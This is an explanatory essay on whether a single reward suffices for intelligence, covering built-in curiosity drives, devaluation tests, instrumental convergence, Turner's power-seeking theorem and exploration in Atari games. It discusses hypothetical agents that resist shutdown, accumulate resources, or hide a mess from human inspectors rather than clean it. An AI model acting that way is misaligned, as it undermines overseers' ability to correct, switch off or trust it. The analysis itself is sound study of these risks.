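# Is Reward Enough? Single-Reward Learning and the Case for Built-in Drives

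## The question and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that raise a score, called its reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that an agent learning to maximise one reward in a rich enough environment could develop general intelligence. It would acquire perception, language, social skill and other abilities because each helps it earn more reward. Other researchers doubt this and think a capable agent also needs drives that its designers must build in, such as curiosity about new things or a drive to gain skill and control.

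The dispute also bears on what advanced agents would pursue. An agent that gathers knowledge only to win games has no reason to continue once the games are over, but an agent with a built-in drive for knowledge does. The same applies to acquiring resources and staying in operation.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

A small foraging animal, or a robot that does the same job, can illustrate the terms. At each time step, the forager receives an observation (what it sees and smells) and chooses an action (a direction to walk). It then receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number (1 if it has just eaten a berry, 0 otherwise). The forager's policy is the rule that determines its actions from what it has observed, and learning means changing that policy.

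The "agent" here is only the part of the animal that learns from reward and makes decisions, as Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. The legs, the stomach and the machinery that computes the reward all belong to the agent's environment. A reward can therefore come from inside the animal's head, for a surprise or even a thought, and the learning works in the same way.

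What the agent tries to maximise is the total reward it can expect over the future, with later rewards usually counting for less. This total is the return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a berry on the next step adds 1 to the return and a berry on the tenth step adds $0.9^9$, about 0.39. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the tenth-step berry adds only about 0.002, so a forager with this discount rate will rarely cross a bare field to reach a better bush.

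The forager can't observe its future return, so the most studied algorithms have it learn an estimate. A value function gives the expected return from each situation $s$, provided the agent goes on following its policy:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Because $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, the agent can correct its estimate for one place using the reward it just got and its estimate for the next place, without waiting for the day to end. Value spreads backward this way, from the berry to the bush and from the bush to the path. A rise in the estimate then works as a reward. Barto compares this to secondary reinforcement in animals, in which a stimulus that has repeatedly come before food becomes rewarding itself.

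### Objective, task reward and internal reward

People use "reward" for several things that need not agree. The designer's objective is what the designer judges the finished agent by, such as whether the forager is still alive in spring. The agent gets the task reward only for the outcome the designer wants, here one point per berry. The internal reward is the number the agent actually trains on, which may be the task reward alone or the task reward with something added. For animals, evolution takes the place of the designer, and the objective is reproductive success.

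Designers are usually advised to reward only the outcome they want. A chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, or it may learn to take pieces and lose. But a reward for the outcome alone can give a program too little information to learn from. In 2016 Reddy and colleagues described a simulated glider that had to gain height in rising air. They first rewarded it at the end of each flight for the altitude gained, with a large penalty for hitting the ground, and it failed to learn. It learned best when they rewarded it at every time step for the vertical speed and acceleration of the wind around it, though neither was a goal in itself.

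A built-in drive is a term that a designer or evolution has put in the internal reward to reward something other than the task outcome. A curiosity drive rewards observations that are new, surprising or informative, so the forager gets some reward for finding a bush it has never seen, even if the bush is bare. A competence drive rewards getting better at producing effects, such as cracking shells, whether or not the shells contain nuts. A drive for control rewards being where actions affect what happens next, so the forager gets more reward at a crossroads than at a dead end.

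Designers commonly add such a bonus to the task reward with a weight that they can lower during training. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) warn that a persistent bonus changes the problem the agent is solving and may move its policy away from the best one for the task. They recommend bonuses that fade as the agent learns about its environment.

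### Why the forager keeps visiting new places

Suppose the forager has picked over the familiar bushes, so a trip to one of them yields a berry one time in ten, while a trip to a bush it has never visited yields one four times in ten. Each trip is a separate choice, so discounting doesn't affect the comparison. The forager goes to a new bush every time. This behavior could have arisen in quite different ways.

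The agent may calculate the answer. A forager with a model of its surroundings compares 0.4 berries with 0.1 and goes to the new bush, giving no weight to novelty itself.

Or it may rely on a stored value. Over hundreds of trips, the learning rule has assigned an estimate of 0.4 to "somewhere new" and 0.1 to "somewhere familiar", and the forager chooses the option with the higher estimate. It keeps no record of why that estimate is higher. A habit, in which the sight of an unfamiliar path triggers the walk without any estimate, would look much the same.

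Alternatively, the internal reward can include a bonus for novelty itself. The forager gets 0.2 for every new bush, in addition to the reward for any berry, so a new bush is worth 0.6 to it and a familiar one 0.1.

As long as new bushes hold berries, all of these foragers make the same choices and eat equally well, so you can't tell them apart by watching. Barto recounts that psychologists had this problem with real animals. Clark Hull's theory was that exploring could attract an animal only because it had led to food, safety or the like in that animal's own past. The evidence went against him. A learned reward stops being attractive unless food keeps following it, but exploring stayed attractive without food. Children also start exploring so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that it leads to such rewards.

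### The devaluation test

An experimenter can tell the explanations apart with a devaluation test, which means removing the benefit that a means used to bring and seeing whether the agent still pursues the means. For example, suppose a frost kills the berries on every bush the forager has not yet visited, and the forager sees the damage from a hilltop.

The planning forager redoes its calculation, gets 0 against 0.1, and makes its next trip to a familiar bush. The forager with the stored value sees the same frost, but its estimate of 0.4 falls only when it walks to new bushes and finds them bare. If each empty trip cuts the estimate by a tenth, it takes 14 trips to drop below 0.1, and then this forager switches to familiar bushes too. The forager with the novelty bonus also stops expecting berries, but its estimate sinks from 0.6 toward 0.2 and stays there. It will keep visiting bare bushes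 as long as there are new ones, missing out on one berry every ten trips.

The psychologists Adams and Dickinson ran a test of this kind on rats in 1981. The rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then let them eat pellets freely with the lever out of reach, and gave some of them injections that caused nausea until those rats refused the pellets. When the lever came back, now disconnected from the dispenser, the rats that had got sick pressed it less from the start, though none of them had ever pressed it and then felt ill. That looks like planning. The following year, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluing the pellets with nausea sharply reduced pressing in the first group but had little effect in the second, apparently because more practice had turned a calculated choice into a habit.

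The test is less clear-cut than the frost example suggests. An agent that hasn't learned of the change will keep acting as before, whatever its reasons. A neural network that has stopped training can't unlearn a habit, so the habit may last indefinitely and look just like a built-in drive. A built-in drive can also fade without any change in reward. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses for information gained shrink to zero once the agent is sure enough how its environment works. A forager with such a bonus on a small island would eventually stop exploring for reasons unrelated to berries. A fair test therefore needs an agent that knows about the change and can still learn, and a steady supply of new things for it to be curious about.

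### Means, ends, and means to almost any end

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps to achieve something else. A terminal value, which philosophers often call a final value, is something it pursues for its own sake. New bushes are an instrumental goal for the planning forager and a terminal value for the one with the bonus. The habit fits neither label well. It began as a means but no longer serves its original end, and the forager acts as if novelty were an end until learning weakens the habit. The designer's ends can also differ from the agent's. A designer who adds a novelty bonus to get more berries wants novelty as a means, but the resulting agent may pursue it even when there are no berries.

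*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something counteracts the tendency, because doing so helps with almost any goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so resisting serves its goal even if nobody built in a fear of death.

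In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the general claim instrumental convergence. A convergent instrumental goal makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Bostrom's candidates are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking and information, better technology, and resources.

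Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", which makes them easy to confuse with built-in drives. They differ from built-in drives because no term in any reward directly rewards them, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explicitly describes them as instrumental subgoals. Bostrom dislikes the word because we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file a tax return, which most do as a means to other things.

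How widely a convergent goal applies depends on circumstances, and gathering information is one example. In the standard formal account, which Bostrom cites, the value of a piece of information is the expected payoff of the best decision made with it, minus the expected payoff of the best decision made without it. Suppose one of two bushes holds a berry and a forager can't tell which. Guessing yields half a berry on average, and looking from the hilltop first yields a whole one, so the look is worth half a berry. If there is also a third bush beside the nest that always has a berry, and the forager can visit only one bush per trip, the look is worth nothing because it can no longer improve the decision. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

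Convergence makes the devaluation test harder to run, because a means that serves almost any end will usually still serve something after the experimenter has removed one benefit. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep acquiring resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as checking has no downside for it and no other action promises more. To an observer, the agent would seem to value resources for their own sake, but they are still only a means. To show a terminal value, the experimenter would have to remove every benefit the means could plausibly bring, or attach a penalty to the pursuit that outweighs any remaining benefit.

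### Capability and values

"Is reward enough?" combines two questions: whether a single task reward is enough to make an agent capable, and what the resulting agent values. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis addresses the first. It differs from the older reward hypothesis, that all goals can be expressed as reward. Their hypothesis concerns the abilities that arise when an agent pursues any one such goal. Omohundro and Bostrom write about the second question and largely take capability for granted. Their agent already has a final goal and reasons well about how to achieve it.

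Answering one question does not settle the other. A forager that learns from berries alone may become excellent at finding them and, with enough practice, also develop a habit of visiting new places that persists after the frost. Another forager may need a novelty bonus to learn anything at all, yet finish with no interest in new places beyond what the berries justify if its designer phases the bonus out during training. A high score on the task is good evidence of capability but poor evidence about values, since all the foragers ate equally well before the frost.

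## The 2021 paper: a squirrel, a kitchen robot and a pebble collector

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton all worked at the AI company DeepMind when they published *Reward is enough*. AI researchers had usually given each ability its own goal, such as labeling objects in images for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why an agent would need each ability (an animal tells crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten) or how to combine the abilities in one system. They propose a single goal that would explain all the abilities.

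### One reward, many abilities

Silver and colleagues argue that the natural world is so complicated that an animal can't get much of what it needs without perception, memory, planning and other abilities. Whatever behavior collects the most reward in that world must show those abilities. They therefore hypothesize that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as means of collecting as much reward as possible.

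The hypothesis describes a good solution without explaining how to find it. A separate conjecture is that an agent that learns effectively by trial and error in a rich enough environment will in practice become generally intelligent. The hypothesis could be true and the conjecture false if the best behavior required language and planning but no practical agent ever learned them.

The squirrel's reward is satiation, or less hunger. To stay fed, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them among leaves and snow, choose where to bury them, remember the spots, and bluff other squirrels about where the nuts are. It gets no separate reward for remembering, but remembering helps it eat more.

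The kitchen robot gets its reward for cleanliness, which a person might judge by inspecting the kitchen now and then. It has to recognise a dirty plate despite clutter and glare, and pick it up without dropping it. To do really well, it would also follow the family's conversation to predict the next mess, and persuade the children to make less mess.

The pebble collector gets one point for each round pebble it collects. At first it needs only to recognise pebbles, pick them up and find its way to a beach. To collect more, it could learn how tides move pebbles, drive vehicles, or make new pebbles from quarried rock. It could also persuade people to help, and eventually build a corporation that collects pebbles.

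Silver and colleagues chose a reward as trivial as collecting pebbles to argue that the choice of reward may hardly matter. A squirrel that maximized its survival time or minimized its pain would still need to see, move and handle things, and so would a robot rewarded for its owner's healthy eating. They claim that even grammar would come from rewards unrelated to grammar, because talking to people helps an agent get food or pebbles. Without this claim the hypothesis would be empty, since a designer can get almost any behavior by rewarding it directly, say with a point for every grammatical sentence.

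How much the pebble collector has to learn depends on its environment. In a laboratory with an endless supply of pebbles on a tray, it could earn the maximum reward by repeating one grasp, and would never need to understand tides. In a 2025 lecture on the paper at McGill University, Precup described most environments in reinforcement-learning research as definitely not rich enough, though the natural world is and some simulated worlds may be. The lecture's subtitle, "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough", places less emphasis on the reward number and more on the agent's interaction with the world. The main practical evidence in the 2021 paper is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess from a reward for the result alone, and the paper concedes that such games are far narrower than anything an animal faces.

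### What the paper concedes

A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn. Some environments therefore require innate knowledge, which comes from evolution in animals and from designers in machines. Silver and colleagues expect learned knowledge to matter more as environments get richer and lives get longer, because no designer can foresee whether an agent will face polar bears or locusts.

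"Reward Is Enough" also doesn't guarantee that an agent will be sample-efficient, meaning that it needs little experience to do well. Learning speed depends on the environment, the algorithm and its built-in assumptions, and the paper acknowledges that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. An agent may also use signals other than reward to learn faster, for instance by predicting its next observations and planning with those predictions.

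"Reward Is Enough" concedes in a footnote that the internal reward may differ from the design goal, as long as the designer chooses it to serve that goal. This is the paper's most important concession for built-in drives. The footnote cites a 2010 study by Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg on the rewards that evolution might favor. A later passage applies the idea to people. Reproductive success may explain the brain a baby starts with, and learning from an intrinsic reward may explain how it develops into an adult brain.

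Sutton went further in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. Sutton said that human rewards probably include intrinsic motivation, meaning that people value understanding the world separately from food and drink.

So the hypothesis doesn't rule out built-in drives. A forager that gets 1 for a berry and 0.2 for a new bush is still maximising one reward. Rejecting built-in drives would require the further claim that the task reward is enough on its own. The pebble example suggests this, because its reward counts only pebbles. But Silver and colleagues never claim that a learner with only that reward would get as far as the corporation in any reasonable time.

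### Evolution or a single lifetime

Two processes in nature could each count as maximising reward. Evolution selects for reproductive success over many generations, while an animal's brain learns from rewards such as food within one lifetime. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that *Reward Is Enough* doesn't distinguish between them. He argues that its claim is trivial if it is about evolution, because evolution plainly produced perception and language. If the claim is about learning within a lifetime, he thinks it is mostly false, because a single reward signal doesn't train everything in a brain.

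To show why a single reward signal shouldn't train the whole brain, Byrnes imagines a man whose brain does learn this way. On a camping trip, the man hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. The learning rule then adjusts every part of his brain to make the experience less likely. He becomes less keen on camping there, as intended. But he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Real brains seem to avoid this by training low-level perception on prediction instead of reward. Byrnes also points to brainstem circuits that compute rewards and appear not to learn at all, and to songbirds, which seem to use one reward for singing and another for deciding to practice.

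The camper example is a good argument against one way of building a learner but a weaker one against the hypothesis. A man who can't see spiders will get bitten, so the behavior that earns the most reward over a lifetime includes seeing them. Sutton drew this distinction in the AIhub conversation when Hanson asked why the paper had so little about how agents model the world: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." On this view, the learner can have as many parts as it needs, trained in whatever way works, as long as together they serve the reward.

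Byrnes anticipated an answer like this and was willing to accept it, but had not read the paper or its title that way. TheText does allow for learners that predict as well as pursue reward, so the charge that the paper is false is mostly wrong. But if the claim is only about "the problem", the title means much less than it appears to.

The charge of triviality isn't quite right either, because evolution shows only that one objective led to human intelligence once. It doesn't show that many simple rewards would do the same, or that one agent could develop such intelligence through its own learning. Vacslav Glukhov, an AI researcher at JPMorgan Chase, notes that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass (Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*), so high reproductive success evidently requires intelligence only of creatures that live in certain ways.

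### Circularity, missing constraints and the single number

Roitblat (2021), in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, argues that the hypothesis is circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures success at achieving them, then explaining intelligence by reward explains nothing. Roitblat compares this to the explanation given by Molière's scholar, that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton nearly concedes the point when he tells Hanson that an agent with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". The claims about particular abilities are not circular, because language and social understanding can be tested without reference to reward. If a pebble collector in the human world gathered many pebbles but had neither ability, the hypothesis would have failed in that case.

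Roitblat also argues that reward can select among behaviors but can't create them. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly like a bat, and AlphaZero began with the rules of its games and a method for searching through moves. A reader replied under the article that nobody in the debate thinks learning starts from a blank slate, and the gazelle passage supports this. An agent can also combine a few simple actions in a vast number of ways that no designer foresaw. But Roitblat is still partly right, because a reward has no effect on learning until the agent happens to do something that earns it. Something else, such as a curiosity bonus, has to make the agent try different behaviors.

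Glukhov objects to the kitchen robot example because the robot could maximise cleanliness permanently by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, he argues, people have to impose outside constraints, which add human intelligence to the system. The best reply is in the 2021 paper, which describes the ability to produce intelligence as often "orthogonal" to the agent's goal. A robot that cleared out a household against the household's wishes would need plenty of perception and planning, so the objection doesn't refute the hypothesis as a claim about ability. The choice of reward still greatly affects what the robot does, even if it may have little effect on how capable the robot becomes.

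A shortcut that required less intelligence would be worse for the hypothesis. If the robot could get a perfect score by setting fire to the kitchen, it would not need language or tact with children. If people inspected the kitchen, that shortcut would fail, but the robot might find it easier to hide the mess from them than to clean it up. The argument from rich environments holds only where such shortcuts don't exist or require as much intelligence as the real job.

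Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept reward maximisation but object to using a single number (a scalar). They think agents need a separate reward for each objective. They point out that a weighted sum of objectives can miss good compromises. Suppose a squirrel must choose one place to spend the day, and each place is scored for food and safety. An open field scores 10 for food and 0 for safety, a hollow tree 0 and 10, and a hedge 4 and 4. With equal weights, the totals are 5, 5 and 4. Any other weights raise the field or the tree above 5 and leave the hedge at 4, so a weighted sum never selects the hedge, even though it is the only place that offers both food and safety.

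But a single number can combine values in ways other than a weighted sum. Scoring each place by the lower of its two values gives 0, 0 and 4, and the squirrel goes to the hedge. Strict priorities, where no amount of food makes up for any loss of safety, are harder to handle. Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that an animal can put off responding to hunger for hours or days but not to pain, and that the value of food relative to water changes as the animal gets hungry or thirsty. A reward that depends on the animal's internal state could handle much of this too. Sutton answers in the AIhub conversation that people make such trade-offs all the time, and that a single number will remain the "null hypothesis" for as long as possible.

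Vamplew and colleagues concede that one outer reward can produce several inner ones, as happened in evolution, but they think it is more practical for designers to specify several rewards directly. This dispute matters less to the question of built-in drives than it seems, because an agent has a built-in drive for new things whether its curiosity reward is kept separate or added into one total.

### The older reward hypothesis

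The problem of strict priorities properly concerns Sutton's earlier reward hypothesis, which says that all goals and purposes amount to maximising total reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories (sequences of observations and actions) and among gambles over histories. A reward can express the goal if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms.

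Four of the axioms are standard conditions for rational choice, from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two prospects, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: its preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: if it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
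- Continuity: given a best, a middle and a worst prospect, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their value by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends only on that step. With all five in place, the value $u$ of a history builds up one step at a time:

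$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward for step $t$, and $h$ is the history that follows it. This has the same form as the forager's return, except that the discount can change from step to step. A squirrel that puts safety strictly first breaks continuity, because it would choose a safe but meager meal over any gamble with the slightest danger. Goals that maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another above a limit can break both continuity and independence.

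None of this settles whether reward is enough for intelligence. "One point per round pebble" satisfies all five axioms whether the collector founds a corporation or never picks up a pebble. Bowling and colleagues call the two hypotheses deeply connected but concentrate on Sutton's reward hypothesis. They also note that if it is right, and if the computer scientist John McCarthy was right to define intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

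### The corporation as a means

Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector as an encouraging example of the abilities a single reward can produce. Its behavior also matches much of Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals. The collector gathers information about tides, develops technology, and gains resources and influence through its corporation, all only as means to more pebbles. Survival would be another such means, as it is for Omohundro's chess robot, although the pebble example leaves it out.

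If many different rewards lead to similar abilities in a rich world, they will probably also lead agents to use similar means, such as knowledge and resources. The hypothesis therefore predicts that agents will seek these without any built-in drive for them. It also predicts that a perfect maximiser will treat them purely as means. If the collector knew that pebbles no longer earned reward, it would abandon the corporation unless the corporation helped it earn the new reward.

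Vamplew and colleagues find the example strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They are concerned that a paper calling for general AI doesn't discuss this danger. The comparison is fair, because the pebble reward has no stopping point and no penalty for taking pebbles from other people's beaches.

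### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the claim that most goals call for the same means. They studied finite Markov decision processes, which are worlds with a limited number of states and actions. The agent always knows which state it is in, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Each state has a reward, and an optimal policy achieves the highest possible return.

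They define a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best achievable return from state $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for starting there, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

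No action is best under every reward function, since a designer could always put the largest reward on being switched off. Turner and colleagues therefore consider every way of reassigning a reward function's rewards among the states. Suppose the pebble collector can end up permanently in one of four states (switched off, at the beach, in the quarry or in the workshop), each with a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and being switched off gets the highest one in 6 of them. In the other 18, a collector that maximises its long-run average reward does best by staying on.

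The general result depends on a symmetry of this kind. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the condition that the set of options at one state must contain a copy of the set at another. The first state then has at least as much power under most reward functions. "Most" means that, among the rearrangements of any given reward function, at least as many favor the first state as favor the second. In Pac-Man, dying at once leads to a single game-over state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open. So most reward functions favor staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

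The original theorem guarantees only that at least half of the rearrangements favor the larger set of options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises that minimum to three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in a small example world, and suggests that in Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million favors dying immediately.

These fractions aren't probabilities that a real system will resist shutdown, because they count every rearrangement equally, whereas designers try to choose good rewards. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises average reward without discounting the future. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions, and they leave open when an agent's power-seeking would take power away from others.

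The theorem also has little to do with what a trained agent values. An optimal policy is defined mathematically by the reward function and the environment, so it has no training history and changes immediately when either of them changes. After the frost, the optimal policy for collecting berries goes straight to the familiar bushes, so it could never show a leftover habit in a devaluation test. A trained forager may have a habit that outlasts the berries, or may never have learned the best policy. Turner later acknowledged that the paper strongly encourages the mistake of treating reward as a trained agent's goal.

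Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. They showed that similar tendencies arise in many decision procedures whose choices can be redirected by changing a setting, such as the reward. This makes their result more relevant to trained systems, but it still describes which choices are common across many settings. If a particular trained agent avoids being switched off, we can't tell from the theorem whether it does so to collect more pebbles, out of habit, or because it values staying on for its own sake.

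## Go and Montezuma's Revenge: two games with rare rewards

Two games show how much Roitblat's objection, that a reward can't create behavior, matters in practice. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go although its only reward was the result, which came after the last move. In Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game, the player has to get past a room full of traps before scoring much. The best-known Atari-playing program from AlphaZero's period averaged zero on it, and the first big gains came from rewarding agents for novelty.

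### How AlphaZero learned from results alone

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. The reward $z$ is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no reward for capturing a piece or surrounding territory.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 short simulations from the current position. These favor moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions, and that the search has seldom tried. The program then picks its real move with probability proportional to the number of simulations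 that began with that move.

Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce this quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first part penalises wrong forecasts of the result. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the penalty is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The second part pulls the network's move probabilities toward $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of simulations that each move received. The last part keeps the parameters small. Much of the improvement comes from the second part, because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The network learns to produce in one pass what took the search 800 simulations, and the next search starts from these better probabilities. The network can therefore learn from every position, even though the reward comes only once per game.

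AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. In Go, AlphaZero took eight hours to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

### What AlphaZero had besides its reward

Silver and colleagues call this learning "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. The term is fair for strategy, since nobody told the program that a queen is worth more than a pawn. But several things outside the reward made it try different moves and learn from them.

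Self-play gave AlphaZero an opponent that was always as strong as it was. A chess beginner who trained only against Stockfish would lose nearly every game, and a reward that is always −1 doesn't show which moves were better. When a program plays Go against itself, every game has a winner and a loser, even if the program moves at random. AlphaZero received its reward only at the end of each game, but it played 21 million training games of Go and so had 21 million wins to learn from.

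The search favors rarely tried moves, a form of exploration that happens in simulation and requires no real games. The designers also added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the program would sometimes explore moves its network had given low probabilities. They scaled the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

AlphaZero also had the exact rules, so it could compute the position after any sequence of moves and determine whether the game was over and who had won. The network's layout matched the grid of the board. The designers cut off chess and shogi games that ran too long and scored them as draws.

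This has much of the effect of a curiosity bonus, but none of it is a built-in drive, because the reward has no term for reaching unfamiliar positions.

### The odds of finding the first key

Montezuma's Revenge has no opponent and gives no guaranteed result. Its first level has 24 rooms. In the opening room the player climbs ladders, dodges a skull, picks up a key and carries it back to one of two doors. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, put the trip to the key at about 70 decisions, each a choice among 18 joystick actions. If only one sequence of choices worked, the chance of hitting on it at random would be

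$$\left(\tfrac{1}{18}\right)^{70} \approx 10^{-88}$$

The real odds are far better. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random player finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps. Many sequences of actions reach the key, because several of the 18 actions often have the same effect and hesitating briefly on a ladder does no harm.

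Suppose the figure is 300,000 steps, or about one success in 4,300 attempts of 70 decisions each. Random play would succeed this often if each decision had an 89% chance of being good enough, since $0.8874^{70} \approx 1/4{,}300$. These odds shrink quickly as more decisions are needed. In Private Eye, another Atari game, an agent needs about 600 well-ordered decisions to reach an important item. At the same 89% per decision, the chance would be about 1 in $10^{31}$.

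DQN, the DeepMind program that made learning from Atari screens famous, mostly takes the action it estimates to be best and occasionally takes a random one, a method called ε-greedy exploration. In Lintunen and Machado's comparison, DQN averages 0 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames of play. The human baseline is an average score of 4,753.

That zero doesn't prove that the reward was out of reach. In 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions, a purely random player would pick up the key more than 150 times. Burda and colleagues similarly note that several agents reliably reach about 2,500 without any special exploration method. With task reward alone, their own agent averaged 2,497, about half the human score, but it trained on 1.97 billion frames, more than a year of continuous play.

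### Paying for rare screens

The simplest curiosity bonus counts how often the agent has been in a situation and pays less each time. In a video game, exact counts are useless because almost no screen ever repeats in every detail. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got around this with a pseudo-count. They used a model that learns how probable each screen is, given all the screens so far. Seeing a screen once more raises its probability, and the size of the rise indicates how new the screen was. If $\rho$ is the probability of screen $x$ before that extra viewing and $\rho'$ the probability after it, the pseudo-count is

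$$\hat{N}(x) = \frac{\rho(x)\,\big(1-\rho'(x)\big)}{\rho'(x)-\rho(x)}$$

A jump from 2% to 3% gives a pseudo-count of 1.94, as if the agent had seen the screen about twice. A rise from 2% to only 2.01% gives about 196. The agent then gets a bonus on top of the game's points:

$$b(x) = 0.05\,\big(\hat{N}(x)+0.01\big)^{-1/2}$$

A completely new screen pays 0.5, and one with a pseudo-count of 100 pays 0.005.

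With this bonus, a DQN agent saw 15 rooms within 50 million frames, against two without it. It averaged 3,439 points after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600. These scores also depended on a change Bellemare and colleagues had made to the learning rule, so that value estimates drew partly on the actual return from each game. Without that change, the agent still explored much more than plain DQN, but its scores soon deteriorated. The bonus helps an agent find a reward, but it doesn't solve the separate problem of learning to get that reward again. A different learning algorithm given the bonus averaged just 1,127 points after 200 million frames.

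### Paying for failed predictions

Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, replaced the counting with a prediction task, which they called random network distillation, or RND. A neural network $f$ with random, permanently fixed parameters turns each screen into a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing. A second network $\hat{f}$ trains on the screens the agent visits and tries to produce the same numbers. It does well on familiar kinds of screen and badly on new ones, so its error can serve as the bonus:

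$$i_t = \big\lVert \hat{f}(x_t;\theta) - f(x_t) \big\rVert^2$$

The RND agent averaged 8,152 points, well above the human baseline. The best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one run visited all of them and finished the level.

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, without rewarding them for game points. These agents consistently found more than half the rooms, and one found 21. They also picked up keys as a means to novelty, since keys open doors to new rooms. The game's designers had the reverse in mind. In four of five runs with the best setting, the agents reached a peak of 6,700 points. They didn't keep scoring at that level, because handling an object stops earning a bonus once it becomes routine.

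How strongly a curious agent avoids dying depends partly on how its designer adds up the curiosity bonus. Most game-playing agents count reward only up to "game over", so dying forfeits all future reward. Burda and colleagues kept counting the curiosity bonus into the next game, and found that agents explored more. Their example is a player trying a risky jump to reach a secret room. If death wiped out everything she could still discover, she might never try. If she loses only the time it takes to play back to the same spot, the jump is worth it.

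### From Go-Explore to 2026

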